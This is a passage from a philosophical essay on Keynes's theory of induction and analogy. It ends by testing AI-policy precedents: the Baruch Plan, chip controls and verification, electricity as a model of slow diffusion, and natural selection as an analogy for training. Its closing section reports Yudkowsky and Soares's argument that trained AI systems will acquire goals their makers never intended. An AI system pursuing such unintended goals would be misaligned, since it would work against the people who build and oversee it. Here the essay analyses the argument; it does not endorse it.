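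All these counterexamples depend on sources that may be unreliable. If the laboratory were certain to be right, the second antibody would raise the probability of disease from 97% to 99.9%, and repeating the test for the first would add nothing. This is close to the situation Keynes had in mind, where we know that each instance really is an instance. His advice is incomplete for people who don't know this, because they may need to repeat a test that gave a surprising result before trying a different one.

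Another objection applies even when the sources are reliable. The philosopher Paul Horwich defended the thesis by arguing that varied evidence eliminates more of the competing hypotheses, which is much the same as Keynes's reason for wanting to remove superfluous resemblances. In *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* (2020), Landes argues that this defence works only in a narrow range of cases. In his example, a favoured hypothesis has three rivals, and it predicts a more varied and a less varied set of evidence equally well. The rivals predict the more varied set almost as well as it does, but they make the less varied set very improbable. If all four hypotheses start at 25%, the more varied evidence raises the favoured one to only 27%, while the less varied evidence raises it to 76%.

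This refutes the idea that any kind of variety will do, but Keynes has a good reply. He wanted to remove resemblances because one of them might be a condition of the result, so the useful differences are those that bear on a rival explanation. Hume could have had seven different instances by eating one egg on each day of the week, but hardly anyone suspects that the day affects an egg's taste. Trying eggs in January and June is better because hens eat different food in winter and summer, and their food may well affect the taste.

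## What must the world be like for analogy to be reliable?

Repeated successes can make a generalisation more probable only if its initial probability was above zero. In *Induction and Analogy*, the third part of the *Treatise*, Keynes argues that this condition holds if the countless properties of things arise from a limited number of underlying ones, an assumption he calls the limitation of independent variety. Two properties found together then have some chance of sharing an origin, and if they do, they will keep appearing together.

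### Why uniformity is not enough

Many logicians had tried to base induction on the laws that every event has a cause and that the same total cause always has the same effect. Keynes thought that both laws could be true and still be almost useless. The total cause of an event may include the whole state of the universe just before it, which may never recur exactly, and we wouldn't know if it did. A doctor who gives a drug to a new patient needs to know what happens when a few circumstances recur and thousands of others are different.

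Keynes thought scientists assume something stronger, which he called the atomic character of natural law. On this view, each part of a system has its own effect, which stays the same whatever the other parts are doing, and the total effect is just these separate effects combined. A kilo of flour adds a kilo to the reading on the scales whether or not there is sugar in the bowl. The parts needn't be tiny. Keynes thought we usually treat a whole individual mind as the unit for mental events.

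If laws were organic instead, each whole would have a law of its own, which nobody could work out from the laws of its parts. Adding sugar to the flour might halve the reading. Nature could still be perfectly uniform, because flour and sugar together would give the same reading every time. But we could learn nothing about that reading by weighing flour alone.

Suppose a scientist wants to predict the effect of every combination of ten ingredients. If the laws are atomic, she can test the mixture without any of them and then with each one alone, which takes eleven experiments. If they are organic, she has to test all 1,024 combinations. With thirty ingredients, she needs 31 experiments if the laws are atomic and more than a billion if they are organic.

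Things can interact even if the laws governing them are atomic. Alcohol and sleeping pills together can kill someone who would have survived either alone, but pharmacologists can explain this by what each drug does to breathing. If the law were organic, no such explanation would be possible.

### Generator properties

Pure gold is yellow, soft and very heavy, melts at 1,064°C, and doesn't rust. Keynes supposed that apparent properties like these arise from a much smaller number of generator properties. An apparent property may come from one generator or from several together, and all the properties that come from the same generators form a group. If each property has only one possible origin, then wherever we find one member of a group we will find the rest.

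Keynes gave no chemical example, but gold fits his theory well. Chemists trace all the properties I listed to the structure of gold atoms, which depends on their having 79 protons.

Three generators, A, B and C, can produce properties in seven ways: A alone, B alone, C alone, A with B, A with C, B with C, or all three together. In general, *n* generators give 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, so a finite number of generators gives a finite number of groups. So when we find two properties together and have no evidence to the contrary, there is a nonzero probability that the second belongs to the group specified by the first.

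Broad worked the theory out in more detail in *The Principles of Problematic Induction* (1928). Suppose there are *n* generators, the condition of a generalisation needs *r* of them, and the conclusion needs *s*. The generalisation is true if everything the conclusion needs is already among the things the condition needs. If every selection is equally likely, the probability of this is

r!(n − s)! / (n!(r − s)!).

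If there are ten generators, the condition needs five and the conclusion needs two, the probability is 22%. If the condition needs eight, it rises to 62%. If the condition needs five but the conclusion needs four, it falls to about 2%. This is a good reason to prefer source and target cases that are alike in many independent ways, and to infer as little as possible from them, as Reid did about the planets.

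Broad pointed out that adding properties to the condition may not help, because the new properties may need no generators beyond those we already have. Counting generators is much like counting Mill's ultimate properties and has the same drawback, which is that we must first know what they are.

Broad also doubted that generators were necessary. In his 1922 review, he asked whether the theory added anything to the assumption that perceptible qualities tend to occur in bundles. By 1928 he had shown how to restate the theory, at least for properties with a single origin, using "coherent sets", his term for sets of properties that never occur without one another. This version assumes less, so it is less likely to be false. It doesn't explain why the properties occur together, which a chemist would want to know, but an argument from analogy requires only that they do.

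### Ten groups, a million, or infinitely many

Keynes gave no numbers, so the following example is a reconstruction. Suppose the properties of a certain kind of thing fall into groups. The condition, φ, picks out one group, and the projected feature, f, is equally likely to belong to any of the groups. If f belongs to φ's group, everything with φ has f. If it doesn't, each new thing with φ still has a one-half chance of having f.

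| Number of groups | Starting probability | Successes needed to pass 50% | Successes needed to pass 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 20 | 27 |
| Infinitely many | 0 | never | never |

Multiplying the number of groups by a thousand requires only about ten more successes, because each success doubles the odds. Twenty generators could produce about a million groups, and twenty successes are enough to reach even odds. So someone with plenty of instances can tolerate great uncertainty about how complex the world is, as long as its complexity is finite. Keynes admitted that he didn't know how many instances a good induction needs, only that the number is finite.

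The starting probability matters much more to an argument from analogy, because such an argument often has only one source case. One success roughly doubles a small probability, which helps someone who starts at 10% but barely helps someone who starts at one in a million. Broad tried to calculate an actual starting probability but gave up, because he saw no reasonable way to assign either the number of generators a typical property needs or the number of properties a typical set of generators produces. He found it "of very little interest" to know only that the probability is greater than zero.

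The last row of the table also depends on the groups being equally likely. If infinitely many groups had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 100%. But the probabilities could instead be a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on forever, and every group would start above zero. Keynes could therefore allow infinitely many groups if he had some reason to favour certain groups over the rest. Limiting the number of groups is only the simplest way to keep each group's probability above zero.

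### Several possible causes

So far each property has had only one possible origin. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, is shiny and yellow like gold but only about a quarter as dense. Someone who had seen only gold might conclude that all shiny yellow minerals are very dense, and pyrites would prove him wrong. In Keynes's terms, the same φ can come from one generator that also produces f and from another that doesn't.

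To support a rule without exceptions, we would need a nonzero probability that φ has only one possible origin, and Keynes did not know where that probability could come from. He suggested that perhaps we should always make the weaker claim "It is probable that any given φ is f" instead of "It is probable that all φ are f". If 95% of the shiny yellow lumps in a stream are gold, the next one is very probably gold, but the chance that the next hundred are all gold is about 0.6%.

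The weaker conclusion requires no new assumption, because if the variety of the world is limited, φ can have only a limited number of origins. Most arguments from analogy need only this weaker conclusion, since they are about a single target case. The Athenians, for example, needed to know how a war with Thebes would go, not how every war between neighbours would.

Broad noticed that an inference is not weakened, and may even be strengthened, when its conclusion has several possible causes. Suppose that both house fires and burnt toast set off a smoke alarm. The alarm does not always mean danger, because it may be only toast, but we can safely infer smoke because both causes produce it.

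He also showed that predicting only the next case still requires laws, because the prediction depends on the generators always producing their properties. So we have to assume that there are universal laws, even though on this theory we may never be able to make any particular law about observable things probable.

### Other people's minds

Keynes's own example is our belief that other people have minds. When we have toothache, we groan and hold our jaw, so when we see someone else do the same, we infer that he is in pain too. Keynes thought this inference was better than almost any other argument from experience. We usually observe only that two things occur together, but here we seem to know directly that the feeling sometimes causes the behaviour. The only remaining doubt is whether the same behaviour might have another cause in other people.

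Actors can groan without being in pain, which refutes the rule that everyone who groans is in pain. But it hardly affects the conclusion that a man groaning in a dentist's waiting room is probably in pain.

An obvious objection is that all the observed cases are one's own. Every toothache I have felt has been mine, but the one I am inferring is someone else's. By Keynes's own standards this seems a serious weakness, because all the source cases share a property that the target lacks, and no experiment could remove it. He answered that all our evidence about the sun comes from the past, yet we still use it to predict tomorrow's sunrise because we judge that the date makes no difference. He thought that if we may ever make such judgements directly, we may also judge that it makes no difference whose experiences they are.

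I don't find this comparison very convincing. Another person has a different body and brain, and either might affect what he feels. The better reply is that his body is like ours in the ways that seem to matter to toothache. He has nerves in his teeth, and the same injections stop him groaning. But this is ordinary evidence of likeness, so it can't give the certainty that Keynes wanted to explain.

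Keynes seems to have had doubts himself. In the previous chapter, he suggested that our belief in other people may need some starting probability for animism, the tendency to see minds everywhere in nature. If so, experience strengthens a belief we are already somewhat inclined to hold. This brings him close to Reid, who pointed out that an angry face frightens a baby who can't have learned what anger is.

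### How little can we assume?

Keynes stated his assumption in three versions, each weaker than the one before:

1. Nothing in the universe is so complex that its qualities fall into infinitely many independent groups.
2. None of the things about which we generalise is as complex as that.
3. Some of them may be, but we sometimes have a probability above zero that the thing we are generalising about isn't.

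The weakest version is enough in principle. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that something has ten equally likely groups of properties, and otherwise it has infinitely many. A generalisation about it then starts with a probability of 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. According to the table, ten successes would still raise that to even odds.

The assumption is about what the world is like, so we would expect to learn it from experience. But on Keynes's view, we can't learn anything general from experience without already relying on the assumption.

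Keynes answers that the assumption needs only a small initial probability, which experience can then increase. Suppose we give limited variety a probability of 1%. If it is true, we are bound to find a great deal of repetition in nature. If it is false, suppose there is one chance in a thousand that we would find so much. We do find it, which raises the probability of limited variety to 91%. The calculation uses only the rules of probability, which hold whether or not the world's variety is limited. Experience could have lowered the probability if nature had turned out to be less regular.

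Broad agreed that this is not circular, but the initial 1% probability still needs a source. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, Keynes risks replacing circularity with an infinite regress, since the assumption gets its starting probability from a more basic assumption, which needs a starting probability too.

Keynes tried to stop the regress by claiming that we can know some things about the world directly. For instance, we know that yellow is a colour from seeing yellow and understanding what "colour" means. He thought that once we understand what our experiences are like, we have a similar assurance that their variety is limited. This seems too hopeful. Someone who doubts that yellow is a colour hasn't understood the words, but someone can understand what gold is and still wonder how many independent groups its properties fall into. Keynes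 didn't claim to have given an adequate reason, and could say only that our confidence might come from some valid principle "darkly present to our minds". Broad concluded in 1922 that it was a mystery how we could know such a thing.

Past regularity is also no evidence for limited variety over the hypothesis that nature has been orderly so far but will become chaotic tomorrow. Both make what we have seen equally likely, so if one was a thousand times as probable as the other at the start, it still is. We all reject the second hypothesis, but not because of our evidence. Keynes would have to appeal again to his direct judgement that the date makes no difference.

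### Broad's argument from machines

In 1928 Broad offered some evidence instead. We can build watches, motor cars and gramophones out of the same few materials, and they behave very differently only because we have arranged their parts differently. He thought this made it at least faintly probable that the variety of the material world arises in the same way. The repetition we find in nature then makes it more probable.

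This is an argument from analogy, with machines as the source case and nature as the target. It is better than Cleanthes' argument from machines because chemists have been able to check its conclusion. They have analysed an enormous number of natural substances and found fewer than a hundred elements in them. But if limited variety must already have some probability before we can trust any analogy, we can't use this one to give it that first probability. If someone started by giving limited variety a probability of exactly zero, no number of examples like the gramophone would raise it.

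Broad thought he had no similar evidence about minds, since nobody can build different minds out of the same parts. He concluded that we have no good reason to give much weight to inductive conclusions about mental phenomena, which would make Keynes's favourite example one of the worst.

I think he went too far. Each of us knows that fever, alcohol and lack of sleep change how we think and feel, so our minds depend at least partly on our bodies. Human bodies are made of much the same materials, which gives some support to the idea that variety in minds is limited, though much less than chemistry gives to the same idea about matter.

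### What counts as a property?

Frank Ramsey objected in *Mr Keynes on Probability* (1922) that limited variety, taken literally, means that there are only finitely many things.

Three generators allow eight kinds of thing, because each generator may be present or absent. If all properties come from generators, two things of the same kind must share every property. But in the widest sense of "property", being this particular pebble is a property that no two pebbles share. So there could be at most eight things in the world. Ramsey reached the same result by counting classes. Since *n* things form 2ⁿ classes, there can be finitely many classes only if there are finitely many things.

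Keynes had partly answered this in advance. He said that his assumption didn't limit the number of things that are "only numerically distinct", such as two pebbles exactly alike. He was thinking of qualities like colour and hardness, and Ramsey said that his objection applied only to a literal reading. But Keynes then has to say which properties count as qualities. That is especially awkward for numbers, to which he also wanted to apply the theory. There are infinitely many of them, and what distinguishes 17 from 19 seems to be just the kind of property that mathematicians study.

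Broad worried instead that we may observe too few properties to be sure that any generalisation about them is true. He distinguished a general characteristic, such as having some colour or other, from a particular value of it, such as being scarlet. Even one general characteristic may have infinitely many values, so only the general characteristics could come from a finite number of generators. But we can observe only a few general characteristics. We can be sure that some generalisation about them is true only if they outnumber the generators, because otherwise each might come from a separate generator.

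We would learn very little even from a true generalisation of this kind. A blacksmith who knows only that anything with a colour also has a temperature can't tell how hot the iron is when it glows orange. Broad thought that laws connecting particular values needed further assumptions.

Ramsey also complained that Keynes neglected Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect. This is a fair complaint about emphasis, since such a pair can be better evidence than many varied confirming cases, but Keynes did mention the method. He quotes a report that a man had caused a spell of very hot weather by living in a place called Kindram, and asks what this superstition is if not the method of difference. The weather got hotter after the man came, but countless other things had changed too. To learn from one contrast, we have to assume that few of the differences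 matter.

### The one exception

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright questioned whether repeated success could ever bring a universal law close to certainty, even if its initial probability was above zero. Broad (1944) explains in *Hr. Von Wright on the Logic of Induction (III.)* that a single exception in an endless series is enough to make the law false. A long run of successes can therefore be likely even if the law is false, so Keynes's second condition for approaching certainty may fail.

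Suppose a bag holds a million counters, one black and the rest white, and we put each counter back after drawing it. The law that every draw will be white is false. Yet the chance that the first thousand draws are all white is 99.9%, and for the first million it is 37%. If we made a longer series of draws from a larger bag, with as many counters as draws and still only one black, the chance that every draw was white would stay at about 37%, however long the series.

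Limited variety doesn't solve this problem, because it limits how many origins a property can have but not how rare an origin can be. If one shiny yellow lump in a billion were pyrites and the rest were gold, we could examine gold all our lives and never suspect that our law was false, though we would hardly ever make a wrong prediction. Similarly, a long run of white counters is excellent evidence that the next will be white, even though it is poor evidence that there is no black one. This is another good reason for Keynes's preference for conclusions about the next case.

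Broad raised a more general difficulty about what "probable" means. If it means "happens often", we can learn how probable something is only by generalising from past cases, which is what we were trying to justify. If it means "reasonable to believe", as it did for Keynes, nothing guarantees that probable conclusions come true more often than improbable ones. So at best, Keynes's theory shows that it is reasonable to trust some analogies, without proving that they will usually be right.

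### When the cases are known to differ

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keynes can show that resemblances raise the probability of the conclusion if there are no known differences between source and target. But Hesse pointed out that if there is a significant known difference, the resemblances do not change the probability. This problem affects nearly every real analogy. We know that Mars is smaller than the earth, for example, so on this result none of Reid's resemblances would make life there more probable.

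The encyclopedia attributes the problem to the way Keynes's system distributes probabilities, which doesn't allow us to learn from experience. Broad had shown how this can happen with another bag. Suppose it holds a hundred counters, and each is equally likely to be any of ten colours, whatever colours the others are. We draw ninety-nine and they are all red. The chance that the last one is red is still 10%. The chance that all hundred are red has risen enormously, but only because there is just one counter left to draw.

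To learn anything about the last counter, we have to think from the start that the counters may have something in common. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody filled the bag with a single colour, which could be any of the ten. After three red counters, the chance that the bag is all one colour rises to about 50%, and the chance that the next counter is red is about 55%.

Hesse proposed a repair of this kind, the Clustering Postulate, which gives extra initial probability to the possibility that things are alike. A defender of Keynes could similarly say that we should give some initial probability to the possibility that Mars's resemblances to Earth include everything life needs, in which case its smaller size doesn't matter. *The Structure of Physical Individuals*, a chapter in the later book *Nature and Necessity*, also seeks a repair. It rejects as unreasonable the extreme view that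 no two properties of a thing are independent, and modifies Keynes's principle to allow a mixture of necessary and contingent properties.

The main objection to both Keynes's principle and Hesse's postulate is that they don't distinguish good analogies from worthless ones. A general preference for likeness would support the inference from swans to line segments as much as the inference from one sample of gold to another.

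Keynes could accept part of this. He thought that people had often found some probability in very weak analogies, and that a theory of induction needn't exclude them. Christiaan Huygens, who discovered a moon of Saturn in 1655, inferred that it was the only one because, with our moon and the four then known around Jupiter, it made six, which people considered a perfect number. The argument looks silly now, partly because we know that Saturn has many more moons. Keynes asked whether Huygens was reasonable only if he turned out to be right. Still, we want to be able to say that the argument was bad even in 1655. Limited variety alone can't explain why, and we also need particular knowledge of what affects the number of moons.

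Bartha tries to justify analogies without assuming anything about the variety of the world. He starts from the principle that problems which are essentially the same must have essentially the same solution. He argues that if two problems might be essentially the same, they might have the same solution. He applies this only when there is a relevant resemblance and no known difference that would defeat the argument, and he concludes only that the idea deserves investigation. This would have been enough for Franklin, who wanted to test his idea about lightning, but not for the Athenians, who had to decide whether to fight.

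In law, analogies have a practical justification that assumes even less about the world. If judges treat similar cases alike, people can predict what the courts will do and plan accordingly. This works because the judges' own decisions make the new case resemble the old one. The Athenian assembly, by contrast, could not decide that a war with Thebes would go the way the war with Phocis had gone.

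## How strong are nuclear weapons, electricity and evolution as precedents for AI?

Governments making policy on artificial intelligence (AI) are in much the same position as the Athenian assembly. They have to act before they know how things will turn out, so people offer them precedents. Some compare AI with nuclear weapons and ask how states might control it. Others compare it with electricity and expect it to change the economy slowly. Still others compare the training of AI systems with natural selection, and fear that the systems will end up with goals nobody wanted.

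### Four tests

We can turn the classical accounts into four questions to ask about any comparison of this kind:

1. What general rule would cover both the source case and the target case, and do we have any reason to believe it besides the source case itself? (Aristotle)
2. How far apart are the two cases, and has experience shown that differences like these don't matter? (Hume)
3. Of the properties that affect the projected feature, which do the cases share, which do they not share, and how much is still unknown? (Mill)
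4. How many source cases are there, and do they vary in the respects in which the target case is unusual? (Keynes)

None of these questions has a numerical answer, partly because there is no settled way to count properties. They can't be answered at all until someone states the conclusion that the analogy is meant to support. Nuclear weapons might be a good guide to whether governments will quarrel over AI but a bad guide to whether inspectors could find it, just as an ox is a better guide to some parts of the human body than to others.

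### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to a United Nations commission. He told the commission it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recalls. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States, which then had the world's only atomic bombs, would have given them up later. The Soviet Union made a rival proposal within days, and by the end of the year the negotiations had failed.

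Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, searched the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about technologies such as AI. One of their conclusions is that states will find it difficult to agree on a workable scheme of international control, even in a favourable political atmosphere. The argument runs:

1. When the atomic bomb was new, the great powers seriously discussed controlling it jointly, but they could not agree.
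2. Advanced AI resembles the atomic bomb in being a powerful technology that rests on fast-moving science and over which great powers compete.
3. So the great powers will find it hard to agree on joint control of AI.

The failure of the Baruch Plan, like the war against the Phocians, fits many rules. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Vanity was also involved. Baruch wrote his own plan partly because he refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal report, which, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory,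 would have relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Each explanation implies something different about AI. If the plan failed because it was unfair, a fairer treaty on AI might succeed. If states never give up sovereignty over important technology, no treaty of this kind will succeed. If Baruch's ego was to blame, the only lesson is to choose negotiators carefully. Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. They are probably right, but this makes it harder to say which cause is likely to recur.

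Their best candidate is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure one side would reveal enough to make the other feel exposed. The Baruch Plan made this worse by starting with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan asked it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

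This rule has support beyond the events of 1946, since political scientists have used the same trade-off to explain why arms control is rare. It also applies to AI. Developers train an AI system in a data centre, a large building full of computers, by adjusting the system until it performs well. An inspector who looks closely enough to confirm that developers aren't training a forbidden system there may also learn what they are training and how.

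Zaidi and Dafoe list five features that make the nuclear case relevant to AI and eleven respects in which it is a poor guide. But a difference weakens an analogy only if it makes the projected feature less likely. Here the projected feature is that agreement on limits will be hard to reach, and most of the differences make that more likely. Private companies develop AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology. AI is already worth a great deal of money, so limiting it costs more. Its dangers are harder to see, and nothing like Hiroshima has demonstrated them. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, it gains little from building more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being an advantage.

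Some of the differences support the opposite conclusion. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the great powers were less completely opposed than the United States and the Soviet Union had been, and knew more about each other. Relations between states can change quickly, unlike the physics of uranium, so anyone who uses this argument has to check whether that judgment still holds.

The argument is weakest on Keynes's test. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that their history is to some extent a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They therefore advise readers to learn from the many decisions within the episode instead of relying on its outcome. This helps, because we can see how officials reacted to secrecy, rumours and bad information on dozens of occasions. But the same few people made most of those decisions in the few years just after one war, so the decisions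 are rather similar, and Keynes gave more weight to varied instances.

### Chips and uranium

A more hopeful argument, also based on nuclear weapons, is that governments could control AI by controlling the chips used to train it. A bomb needs fissile material, such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons largely by keeping track of this material. Similarly, training an advanced AI system takes enormous computing power, or "compute", from thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

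Hatz describes several proposals built on this idea. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips give governments leverage that data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, don't, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Under "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", participating countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict other countries' access to essential inputs.

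The argument here rests on an explicit rule that states can control a dangerous technology by controlling a physical input it needs, provided that input is scarce and easy to trace. The rule is plausible, and it explains why the number of such inputs matters more than any general likeness between a bomb and a computer program. It is less clear whether chips are scarce and traceable enough for the rule to apply to AI.

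The analogy between AI chips and uranium partly holds. Both are scarce and solid, but chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. Physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. The most serious difference, which Sastry and colleagues point out themselves, is that a model's weights can be copied. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine what the finished system does. Someone who steals them can make any number of copies, which is impossible with stolen plutonium, and needs far fewer chips to run the system than its makers needed to train it.

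Like Mill's fact about air on the moon, this fact about copying is a difference that a long list of likenesses can't make up for. It shows that controlling chips can't limit AI as fully as controlling uranium limits the bomb. Controls on chips might still delay a country that wants to train its own system, but they would do much less to stop one that had obtained somebody else's.

As for the number of instances, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements and more than fifty years of experience with them. Outside the nuclear field, he finds only two such major arms agreements since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-defunct treaty on conventional forces in Europe. He argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than the verification problems already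 solved for nuclear weapons, provided that negotiators focus on hardware and develop the methods in time.

Many of the dozen agreements were between the same two governments and concerned the same kinds of weapon, so by Keynes's standard the Chemical Weapons Convention may support Baker's argument more than several further nuclear treaties would. Private companies make chemicals for thousands of peaceful purposes, and inspectors visit their factories. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in its private ownership and civilian uses, so success in verifying the chemical treaty is evidence that these features don't make verification impossible.

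Critics of the nuclear analogy usually say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for it to be useful. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one purpose. Hatz replies that many uses of the analogy don't depend on close similarity. Strategists can take from it concepts such as deterrence and examples of what not to do, and it makes radical proposals easier to discuss.

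Hatz's reply is convincing about radical proposals. In 1946, influential Americans considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly, which refutes the claim that no powerful country would ever think of giving up a technological monopoly. Reid admired this use of analogy in Butler, and it needs only one case. Zaidi and Dafoe add that some of the support was cynical, so the example shows that a powerful country might consider giving up a monopoly, not that it would give one up. Borrowing concepts is harmless too, because a strategist who borrows the idea of deterrence still has to show that it applies.

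The warnings, by contrast, are predictions. If someone says that an AI treaty will fail if it locks in one country's lead, because the Baruch Plan did, the prediction is only as good as the likeness between the cases. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a comparison shows that a successful nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. That can be useful to discover, but nuclear history only suggests the question, and the evidence for the answer comes from what we know about AI.

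### Steam, electricity and computers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a different set of precedents. They predict that AI will transform the economy and society slowly, "on the timescale of decades". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They present their prediction as the median outcome and don't give a probability for it.

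Several earlier technologies took a long time to raise measured productivity. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that the steam technologies behind America's industrial revolution took nearly fifty years to show up in the productivity statistics. For the first 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine, productivity grew by less than 1.5% a year. In 1915 growth doubled, and it stayed high for a decade. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, recalls the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. It did not appear there until the late 1990s.

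Factories show why the gains from electricity took so long, an example Narayanan uses in his slides for a World Bank conference. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order that suited the work. That required new buildings, new skills and managers who had thought of reorganizing the factory this way.

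So the argument gives a cause for the delay. A general-purpose technology has its main effects only after people have reorganised their work around it, which takes decades. As with Aristotle's explanation of the salty sea, we can ask whether the same cause applies to AI. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains one way it might. Researchers usually measure AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and the easier a task is to test with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the complicated work that professionals do. A system can therefore do well on benchmarks and still take a lot of work to fit into a professional's job.

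Narayanan and Kapoor also have evidence about AI itself. Narayanan cites survey results in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or pictures, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If 40% of workers had done all of that, each would have used it for between half an hour and three and a half hours of a forty-hour week. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds more figures from before the autumn of 2025:

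- Almost a year after ChatGPT users could first choose "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users did so on any given day.
- In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.
- ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million.

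The last figure is already out of date. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that "deployment is not diffusion". People can have access to a tool, and even open it every week, without changing how they work.

This is a fair reply, but it also limits what any of these figures can show. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in ten years and someone who expects it to take forty should both expect a small share of working hours in the first two or three years. The figures are therefore evidence against the view that the transformation has already happened, but they hardly help us choose between forecasts of when it will.

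The figure for thinking models may even be evidence against slow adoption. According to the newsletter, their use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically whether to think at length. Earlier use had been low largely because people had to select these models from a menu, rather than because of stubborn habit. Some obstacles to adoption, like the factory shafts, take a generation to remove, but others disappear when a company changes its product, and it's hard to tell in advance which are which.

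On Keynes's test, this argument is much better than the nuclear one because it has four source cases, which come from different centuries and use quite different physics. The cases are not fully independent, though, because electric motors and combustion engines spread at the same time, and a single slump in the American statistics is used as evidence for both. In the invented example about the Athenians' wars, four bad cases raised the probability of a rule from 10% to 64%. If two of the four count as one case, the probability rises only to 47%.

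The length of the delay also depends on the starting date we choose. For computers, it was about 45 years counting from the first commercial machines and about 25 counting from the first microprocessor. For AI, we could count from ChatGPT in 2022 or from the programs of the 1950s. If we count from the 1950s, most of the delay is already over.

More importantly, the four cases may share superfluous resemblances. In all four, users had to buy and install expensive machinery, whereas AI reaches most of its users through computers and phones they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this difference but say it has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because habits and institutions still take time to change. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost.

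In all four precedents, people had to do all the reorganising, because a technology such as the steam engine couldn't redesign a factory. This shared feature is harder to dismiss. AI systems can write software and draft plans, so they may do part of the reorganising. They may also help to build better AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that this wouldn't overcome the obstacles, because the obstacles lie in laws and organisations, outside the technology. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The four precedents can't be used to test this, because none of them involved a technology that could help in these ways.

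*AI is Not Normal Technology* also criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for arguing that because impacts arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. A slow transformation could still be of a completely new kind. This criticism is logically correct, but it doesn't affect the prediction about speed. It would matter if someone used how long electricity took to have its effects to argue that AI will never do anything electricity didn't.

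Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks, like its benefits, arise when people deploy it and not when they develop it, so society has time to respond. But the historical delays are delays in average productivity, and accidents can happen before average productivity rises. In 1896 a car killed a pedestrian in London, long before cars had much effect on the British economy. If one laboratory or one criminal can do serious harm with a new AI system, the slow rebuilding of factories is no reason to expect the harm to come slowly.

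### Natural selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to give a very powerful AI system the goals they want. Their main comparison is with evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, begins with squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter and have young, so modern squirrels hide nuts by instinct. They don't do it to have descendants, and may not even know that there will be food later.

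People are a more worrying example because we are clever enough to see what has happened. Sweetness was a good sign of nutritious food for our ancestors, so we evolved a taste for it. Now that we can manufacture sweets, the same taste makes us ill. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more descendants, but it produced people who want sweet food, friendship and music, and who often use contraception.

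Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent. They give the system some text, measure how far its predictions are wrong, and calculate how the error would have changed if each of its billions of weights had been slightly different. Then they nudge every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The argument is:

1. Natural selection adjusted our ancestors according to the results of their behaviour, without any understanding of what was going on inside them.
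2. We ended up wanting things that had gone along with leaving descendants, rather than descendants themselves.
3. Gradient descent also adjusts an AI system according to its outward behaviour, and developers don't understand the result.
4. So a trained AI system will end up wanting something other than what its makers intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion than line 4. In a passage their critics quote, they say a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

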